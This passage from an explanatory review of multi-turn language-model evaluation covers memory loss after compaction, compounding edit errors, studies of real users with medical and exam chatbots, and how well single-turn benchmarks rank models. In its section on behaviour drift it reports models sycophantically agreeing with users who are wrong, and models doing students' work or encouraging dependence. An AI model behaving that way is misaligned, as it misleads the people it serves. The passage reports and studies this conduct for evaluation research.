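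When a conversation history gets too long, the software around the model may replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what models can still find before and after compaction. They showed an assistant six charts and screenshots, then continued the conversation on unrelated topics. They saved the conversation at about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, and again after compaction.

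The assistant got the same 200 questions at each of these four points. Half had answers in the material, and the other half were similar questions without one. Each question went to a fresh copy of the conversation so that no question could affect the next. The assistant had to say whether it could answer, name the source and give the answer. The table shows how often it got both the source and the answer right on the answerable questions.

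| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 | 80,000 | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 20.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

GPT-5 hardly changed, while Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 54% to 1%. None of these models is among today's best, so the table is better evidence about small open models than about leading assistants. Compaction also helped some of the models that had done worst at 80,000 tokens, probably because the summary restated some of the old facts.

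A model can answer correctly without finding the evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B was asked for the username in a fitness profile that the user had shared. It gave the right name at both 23,000 and 80,000 tokens, but at 80,000 it could no longer identify the source. A test that checks only the answer would give both replies the same score.

The models could also look things up with a tool, but most of the open models rarely did, even when they were failing. Telling the models to use the tool before answering raised the three Qwen models' scores by 14 to 21 points at 80,000 tokens, but lowered them by 8 to 26 points after compaction. In one case, the tool ran but returned nothing.

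At 80,000 tokens, using the tool also made Qwen3-VL-30B 76 percentage points more likely to claim it could answer questions that had no answer. Without the matched unanswerable questions, the tool would have looked like a clear improvement.

The added turns also added tokens, so MIRAGE can't show whether the number of turns or the length of the text hurt performance. Putting the same unrelated text into one long message would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that longer text alone harms reasoning, even when the model can still locate the evidence. Length is therefore a likely cause before compaction, especially since the added turns were unrelated to the questions.

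After compaction, a tester also needs to check whether the fact is still in the summary or the stored files, because the model can't recover it if the software has discarded it. Changing the summary's format to list a source for each fact helped only a little. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right source 95% of the time instead of 79%, but it still got both the source and the answer right only about 45% of the time.

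### Errors that build up in a document

When an assistant makes a mistake in a file, the next edit starts from the damaged version. To measure how these mistakes accumulate, Laban and colleagues used DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit comes with a second one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

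A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers can measure errors without writing a correct answer for every edit. A program compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. A model that made no edits would also get full marks, so the researchers checked that models attempted them.

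The main test has ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The scores show how much of the original content survived:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the main exception, with 17 models keeping it essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown the difference between them.

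Most of the damage came from a few large errors. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many others left the document almost perfect. With GPT 5.4, 55% of runs had at least one of these errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced mistakes. A user who checks only that every entry is still there could miss those mistakes.

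Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees the current documents and one complete instruction but no earlier messages. A long conversation therefore can't be the cause here. Errors pass from one edit to the next only through the file.

The amount of text still matters. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those of about 10,000. The model also normally received some related files it didn't need. Leaving them out made almost no difference to its score at the two-edit mark, but raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

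The damage doesn't appear to speed up in Laban and colleagues' figures, although they describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept losing 5.7% of what remained, it would have finished with about 56%, well below its actual 71.5%. In a longer run of 100 edits, its score kept falling, but more slowly, and ended at 58.7%. The slowdown may be partly because the test repeats some edits. Researchers could check directly whether errors compound by giving the model an undamaged copy before each round trip and comparing the losses with those from damaged copies. If the losses were about the same, the errors would simply be adding up.

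Giving models tools to read and write files and run code didn't help. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3% with these tools, three points lower than without them, although the researchers used only a basic set-up. They expect more damage when instructions are incomplete and arrive over several turns. But nobody in the simulation looks at the document between edits, and a real user might notice an error and correct it.

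### Does a model's behaviour drift?

A model can remember everything in a conversation and still behave worse as it goes on. One concern is sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. MultiChallenge has 50 conversations that test for it. In one, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and says the user must register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that the device is connected, so all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models at the time agreed, although this contradicted the assistant's earlier instructions.

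This failure doesn't require a long conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues note that models often abandon an earlier answer when the user repeats the question or mildly doubts the reply. This can happen in the second turn, so the cause is what the user says. To show that models agree with users more over time, a test would need several rounds in which the user disagrees and, for comparison, an equal number of neutral rounds, like the neutral questions in Chen and colleagues' study.

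Some behaviour is a problem only when repeated. An assistant does nothing wrong by once inviting a lonely user to come back and talk, but doing so in every reply could encourage dependence. A tester who graded each reply separately might approve all of them.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) grades whole conversations. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 specific behaviours, some desirable and some harmful. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred. In one example, a student can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the assistant to choose. In the third turn, the student mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. The judge checks whether the assistant still encourages the student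 to weigh up the options.

The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. On psychological topics, they avoided the harmful behaviours in only 44.6%. They were especially poor at supporting learning, and often did a student's work instead of helping the student do it.

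These rates are probably higher than the rate of harm in everyday use, because the simulated user has instructions to bring out failures. Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. In a smaller experiment, removing the instructions to seek failures lowered the failure rate only from 39.8% to 35.9%, and the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. The grading is also imperfect. In 83.3% of cases, most of the experts who reviewed the case agreed with the judge model.

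ImpactBench gives one verdict per conversation, so its pass rates can't show whether a model started well and got worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe conversations in which the model went from helping with a decision to making it for the user. The judge could grade the first and last replies separately to measure how common this is. But the user's messages also change during a conversation, so a weaker last reply might only mean that the last message was harder to answer.

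Tests of how models respond to people in distress have the same problem. GeekWire reports on mPACT, a test led by clinicians at the start-up Mpathic. It covers conversations about suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. Leading models generally avoided harmful replies and often recognised signs of distress, but their replies fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a crisis. This finding doesn't show whether replies get worse as a conversation continues.

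A researcher could test for that by giving a model the same message from a distressed user in three places: at the start of a conversation, after twenty turns on neutral topics, and after twenty turns about the user's troubles. If the reply were weaker after the neutral turns, the cause would be the length of the text or the number of turns, and the researcher could find out which by putting all the neutral text into one message. If the reply were weaker only after the turns about the user's troubles, the cause would be the content of those turns.

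## What changes when real people use the model?

In most of the multi-turn tests so far, a program or a stored script supplied the user's messages. Those tests can show that a model handles scattered information badly, but they can't show how good an answer a person reaches with its help. To measure that, researchers give people a problem, let them talk to a model about it, and grade the answers they submit. They also grade the model's own answer to the same problem and the answers of people who worked without a model.

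*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sets out HALIE, a framework for testing models with real users. It distinguishes a model from the system people actually use, which also includes the screen they type into and the software that builds the model's input. In one experiment, 342 paid online workers answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with and without help from one of four early models. People with a model usually did better than either the people or the model alone. On nutrition questions, the model that scored worst by itself tied for best as an assistant, but this could be chance because there were only six questions per subject.

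In HALIE's crossword task, users rated the strongest model as the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it clearly improved their solutions on only one and made them worse on another.

### A randomised test of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

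Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described symptoms along with irrelevant habits and medical history. The participant chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions that seemed relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

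To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 48% at most | no significant difference from people using a model |

(The 48% is calculated from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the people using models.)

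The study's best-known result, the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, measures how often a condition was named correctly. What a patient does next matters more, and the gap there is much smaller. The models alone chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time on average, and Llama 3, at 48.8%, was not significantly better than the people using it.

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on online searches or their own judgement were better at naming conditions than people who used a model, but there was no significant difference in how well they chose a course of action. The researchers write more broadly on the study's web page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

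### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario. When they talked to participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first measure and the second, and by at least 34 more between the second and the third.

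To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

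The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

Part of this second loss comes from the scoring. Participants lost no points for listing wrong conditions, so one who copied down everything the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as the real participants, without understanding the case any better. The models' scores when tested alone would also be inflated if they gave longer lists than people did. So people ignoring good advice can't explain all of the 34 points.

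### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods could predict these results, which would make recruiting people largely unnecessary. For the first, they selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each scenario and model, they compared the model's exam score with the score of the people who used it. The scores were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

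The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

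The researchers then checked whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a ten-point difference among people. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action and around zero for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulation's average scores were also too high. Researchers have run a similar check with human participants on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

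### Exam questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared models working alone with people using them, on many more problems. They took 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, for a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer. Half the workers tried each of the nine questions alone before using the model, and the other half used the model from the start.

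The researchers also gave the models each full question 50 times and let them answer in their own words. The table compares these results, as percentages, with those of the people who went straight to the model.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
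| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

People using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone in mathematics and physics. They still gained a lot from it, since people working alone got only 41% of the high school questions right. People using Llama did about as well as the model alone in four subjects and much better on moral scenarios. But people without a model scored 79% on moral scenarios, so Llama may have slightly lowered their scores. Overall, GPT-4o scored about 25 points higher than Llama when the models answered alone, but only 9 points higher when people used them.

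The size and even the direction of the gap between a model's score alone and its users' score depend on how the tester runs the model alone. Many leaderboards let a model answer only with a letter, so it can't write out its reasoning first. GPT-4o scored 49% on high school mathematics under that rule and 85% without it. Its users scored 70%, which is 21 points above the first score and 15 below the second.

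To see why people did worse than GPT-4o alone, Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which a participant using the model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly all 50 times by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in the rest. In 69%, the participant's first message wasn't a close rewording of the question, and it often left out something essential, such as a number. So in most of these conversations the model never gave the right answer, whereas in the Oxford study more than half of the loss in performance came after the model had given a correct answer. One likely reason is that the Oxford participants usually had several suggestions to choose from.

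Participants couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to retype or rephrase it. Chang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people with a question of their own usually have no text to paste. That argument is stronger for questions about symptoms than for homework problems, which students can often paste in or photograph.

People also corrected the models. On questions that a model nearly always got wrong by itself, about half of the participants who answered correctly did so without getting the right answer from the model. When participants first tried a question alone and then used a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

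Chang and colleagues used these conversations to train a simulated user. They tested it on new questions by correlating its accuracy on each question with that of real people. With training, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Before training, the simulated user was a worse predictor than the model's own score, which had correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama.

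### Has the difference narrowed with newer models?

Four studies with human participants came out in 2026, but they use data collected in 2025, and none repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model. Only one compares people using models with the models alone on the same questions.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to people with little experience of the subject. Those with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered about 17% correctly, compared with 5% for those who had only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than people did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and people using them scored 25%. On a test about pathogens, both scored 41%.

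People using models did beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 28% to 21%. A few participants had found some of the study's exam questions posted in full online, which weakens this exception. The study was also small, with only ten people answering the written questions. Still, it suggests the gap remained on some tasks with the leading models of mid-2025.

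Two larger trials measured whether access to a model improved results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory, with models selected for their benchmark scores. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. Neither trial measured how well a model would have done alone, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

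The most encouraging result comes from a system that leads the conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, before they saw a doctor. AMIE tracks the possible diagnoses and the information it still needs, and chooses its questions accordingly. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%.

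That is well above the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which a model named a relevant condition, although the patients and scoring were different and staff at the Boston clinic had ruled out emergencies beforehand. Brodeur and colleagues graded AMIE's list, not what the patients concluded from it, so their result doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when people choose among its suggestions.

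Ordinary assistants still tend to give advice before they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in July 2026, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using scripted messages from four invented patients. One patient begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. None of the models began by asking this patient about long-term illnesses or medicines. Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies included home-care advice. Most of the first replies also asked questions, but a patient who stopped reading at the advice might never have answered them.

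### How much of the gap is the model's fault?

The gap between a model's score and its users' scores arises because people leave out information, the model fails to ask for it, and people disregard some of what the model tells them. Some researchers would count the whole gap against the system, because people who are ill can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, and finding out is part of a doctor's job. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

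Developers can also change how much a model asks. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, the number of conversations that opened with home-care advice fell from 9 to 0. But only one of the three models then began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this failure to training, arguing that models have the knowledge to ask but not "the objective to ask".

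The users' score can also change when the model doesn't. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 for thinking about an illness they didn't have, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might be too frightened to. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model, which is not a fault in the model. Making models more persuasive would not be a safe remedy for disregarded advice, because two thirds of the conditions the models suggested in the Oxford study were wrong, and people would have adopted more of those too.

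The model's score on its own is also an unfair target for its performance with real users. Doctors wrote the Oxford scenarios so that the right course of action would be clear to a professional, and no assistant gets such a complete account from a worried person at home. Part of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from the doctors' work in writing the scenarios.

A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public should count the whole loss, because patients will bear all of it. The fairest comparison is then with the control group, which contains the same kind of people and shows how well they would do without the chatbot. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to separate the causes of the loss. Doctors could read only what each user typed and judge whether it was enough to identify the condition. If it wasn't, they could check whether the model had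 asked for the missing information. To measure how often people disregard good advice, researchers could show new participants a correct reply and count how many follow it.

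## Do single-turn scores still rank models correctly?

Someone choosing between two assistants needs to know only which is better, not exactly how often each one fails. This is the best argument for single-turn benchmarks. Their scores may be too high for real conversations, but if every model loses about the same share of its score in conversation, the ranking stays the same, and a single-turn test is much cheaper to run. The sharding experiment gives that assumption some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly the same share of their scores when tasks arrived in pieces.

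### The same request with and without earlier turns

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on ten models, starting from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark of everyday instructions. For each instruction, a judge model compares the tested model's reply with one written by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, corrected for reply length.

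TurnWise places synthetic user turns on related topics before an instruction, for up to eight user turns in total. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, gets an answer, and then asks the model to describe, as a sports commentator, the winning play in the final seconds of a championship game. The history is fixed, and the assistant's replies in it come from the reference model. Each added turn is a complete request, and the final instruction still makes sense without the earlier turns. This makes TurnWise an episodic test, and a mild one, since nothing is missing from the last message.

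GPT-4.1 then judges the final reply in two comparisons. The absolute comparison is with the reference reply to the instruction alone, as in AlpacaEval. The self comparison is with the tested model's own reply to the instruction alone, so a score below 50% means the model usually did worse after a conversation.

| Model | AlpacaEval | TurnWise, absolute | TurnWise, self |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
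| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

The ten models rank in almost the same order in the AlpacaEval and absolute columns, even though nine of them scored below 50% against themselves.

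Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Six of the ten models have the same rank in both columns. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 swap places, and so do Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 Nano. These four models each move by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/990, or about 0.98. The pairs that swapped were 0.1 and 1.6 points apart on AlpacaEval, and every score comes from a single run, so the swaps may be due to chance.

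A model can do worse than its own single-turn replies and still keep its rank because the models differ so much in general ability. Their AlpacaEval scores span 72 points, and the conversation changed no score by more than 8. The choice of opponent probably matters too, because GPT-5 Chat is so much better than the old GPT-4 that a slightly worse reply usually still wins. A small decline can decide the result when the opponent is the model's own single-turn reply, which is about equally good.

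The models rank quite differently in the self column, which has a correlation of only 0.39 with AlpacaEval. Qwen 3 8B, for example, is seventh on AlpacaEval but first here. How much earlier turns hurt a model's performance is only weakly related to how good the model is overall. This supports Graf and colleagues' view that multi-turn ability is a separate dimension, although in this test that dimension is small.

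### Could shorter replies explain the losses?

Judge models tend to prefer longer replies. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 44.5 to 53.5, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected for length and formatting. A model may write less late in a conversation because an earlier reply covered some of the material. A judge could then prefer the longer single-turn reply even if the shorter one suited the user better.

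The absolute comparison corrects for length but the self comparison doesn't, and Graf and colleagues don't report how long the replies were or how much they repeated earlier ones. GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing in the absolute comparison but won only 41% and 40% of the comparisons with themselves. Length could explain that difference. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 Chat and the two Olmo models, which lost 5 to 8 points even with the correction. The evidence that some models got worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that nine of ten did.

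Another possibility is that the models imitated the weaker replies in the history. When Graf and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is even weaker, the scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by at most 2 points. Graf and colleagues didn't report the same check for the GPT-5 models, whose scores could fall further if they imitated an old model.

### What 10,000 synthetic conversations changed

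Graf and colleagues also made training data by adding turns before recorded WildChat prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the user messages in these turns, which either reworded the prompt, as a dissatisfied user might, or asked related questions.

Training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 of these conversations raised its score from 30.1 to 42.9 in the self comparison and from 10.0 to 24.1 in the absolute comparison, close to its AlpacaEval score of 25.1. The same training lowered its score on MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4 and on a test of following instructions from 81.3 to 76.7. Adding multi-turn examples at a later stage, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, gave smaller gains but avoided most of these losses.

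Multi-turn conversations account for only part of the improvement. In a separate run, a mixture that also included conversations in which a model had played both sides raised the self score from 30.1 to 41.9. When the researchers cut every conversation in the mixture to one turn, the score still reached 40.2, so most of that gain came from having more chat data of any kind. The extra turns mattered more in the absolute comparison, where the score reached 20.7 with full conversations and 16.9 with single turns.

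These experiments also contain the study's best evidence against relying on single-turn scores. Training on the 10,000 conversations barely changed the early Olmo model's AlpacaEval score, which rose from 23.9 to 25.1, but more than doubled its score in conversation. AlpacaEval also ranked two of the versions trained on pairs of replies in the opposite order from their conversation scores. The version with the best AlpacaEval score in that group, 50.1, was trained on the added conversations cut to a single turn. It scored 38.6 in the absolute comparison of conversations, while a version that scored only 44.7 on AlpacaEval scored 43.4.

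### How well benchmarks predicted human votes

In 2024, several teams defended their benchmarks by showing that the scores ranked models in much the same order as the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors. Li and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.93 for Arena-Hard-Auto, using 20 models and votes up to April 2024. Lin and colleagues reported about 0.97 for WildBench on 14 models. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval* by matching each question in a set that people had asked on the web with a similar one from an existing benchmark, so that they could grade answers automatically. They reported correlations of 0.93 for the full set and 0.96 for a harder subset. Most of the existing benchmarks they examined predicted the votes much less well, especially those limited to one subject.

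Figures like these depend on which models the researchers compare. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), which used nine models, the correlation was 0.86 for Arena-Hard-Auto and 0.56 for MMLU. A benchmark can also have a high correlation but leave the order of similarly ranked models uncertain. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 in Li and colleagues' comparison, but its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto.

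More realistic prompts did not produce a better ranking of models. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 when they used 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, compared with 0.92 when they used 250 prompts filtered for difficulty and precise wording. Most models handle easy requests well, so those requests do little to distinguish them.

The larger problem is that most of the votes are on short exchanges. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that only about 18% of conversations from April to July 2025 had more than one turn when the user first voted. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that the share was 11% of 137,113 votes on a similar French site. If a benchmark predicts these votes, that is mostly evidence that it predicts what people think of a first reply.

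Longer exchanges also favour somewhat different models. Since 2025, visitors to the Arena site have been able to continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. When LMArena included these later rounds, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Part of the reason is that each new model has to continue from another model's replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less in the second round when the earlier reply came from another Gemini model. Formatting may matter too. On the French site, heavier use of bold type was associated with 30% better odds of winning in single-turn votes and 7% better odds in longer conversations, although this difference may be because people who continue a conversation have different tastes.

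A more recent comparison uses dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden terms or negotiating over a set of objects. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' game scores with their results on other evaluations, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models come in the same order in both rankings. The correlation was 0.60 with Arena votes, 0.40 with GPQA (hard science questions) and zero with BrowseComp (web research). Five models make ten pairs, so 0.60 means that eight pairs agreed and two didn't, and zero means an even split. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that game rankings are closer to vote rankings than to exam rankings.

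### When the order changes

In TurnWise, the user's last message is always a complete request. The conversations that Tack and colleagues built are harder, because the user reveals details, corrects them and switches task. Their published scores for nine models allow the same calculation as above, with tied models sharing a rank:

| Task | Range of single-turn scores | Rank correlation with evolving conversations |
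|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp+) | 17–65 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.5–99 | 0.86 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 56–86 | 0.67 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 61–80 | 0.21 |

The order held up best in web research, where the models' single-turn scores were furthest apart. On database queries, eight of the nine models had single-turn scores between 72 and 80, and there were only 100 questions, so the original order was partly due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third place, with 76, to last, with 53. Gemini 3.1 Pro started a point behind it and finished 19 points ahead. The limit on tool calls distorts the result for software bugs. Surprisingly, the order in arithmetic survived fairly well, although all nine models had started within 3.5 points of one another.

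Safety rankings can also change between single messages and conversations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations in which a risk to a teenager emerges gradually. In one type of conversation, the user builds a relationship with the assistant and later appeals to its loyalty. The single-message and conversation rankings had a correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B moved from sixth place on single messages to first in conversation, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite moved from third to eighth. The two parts of the test use different scenarios, which may explain some of these changes instead of the extra turns.

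### Which decisions a single-turn score can support

A large lead on a relevant single-turn test is a good reason to prefer a model for ordinary chat. In TurnWise, the effect of earlier turns on the ten models' scores ranged from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 2.4, so earlier turns could not have reversed a lead of much more than 10 points between them. On Tack and colleagues' database queries, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 20 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a lead would have to be about twice as large to be reliable.

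The leading models are now too close for buyers to choose between them on single-turn scores alone. The top ten models on the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November were within 26 rating points of each other. On the usual scale for such ratings, the first model would win about 54% of votes against the tenth. A buyer can use single-turn scores to draw up a shortlist, but then needs to try the models on conversations like the ones their users will have.

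Single-turn scores are a poor basis for estimating failure rates, even when they rank models correctly. On complete arithmetic problems, GPT 5.5 failed 1% of the time and Mistral Large 3 failed 4.5%, which makes Mistral look more than four times as likely to fail. In evolving conversations, the rates were 19.5% and 26.5%, so GPT 5.5 was still better, but Mistral was only about 1.4 times as likely to fail. A company that planned around GPT 5.5's single-turn failure rate would have seen almost twenty times as many failures as it expected.

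A single-turn test can reveal that a model lacks a skill, such as writing a correct database query, but not that it loses track of a conversation. Even an overall multi-turn score can hide this. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tested 22 model configurations on six skills in Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Models that were good at one skill tended to be good at the others, but not reliably (the rank correlations between skills ranged from 0.47 to 0.90). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same overall score (71.7 and 71.6). But Claude scored 83.4 and Gemini 53.8 on keeping track of values that the user had revised, while Gemini scored 76.6 and Claude 49.9 on working out what a word like "it" referred to many turns earlier. In one conversation where the user changed a price several times, Gemini gave a price that the user had already replaced. A single-turn version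 of the question would have contained only the current price, so it could not have revealed this mistake.

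## How can recorded conversations be turned into test cases?

Recorded conversations contain real requests in users' own words, but no reference answers. To build a test from them, someone has to choose conversations, decide where the tested model takes over from the original one, and write down what a good reply must contain. Any of these choices can make the test very different from the recorded conversations.

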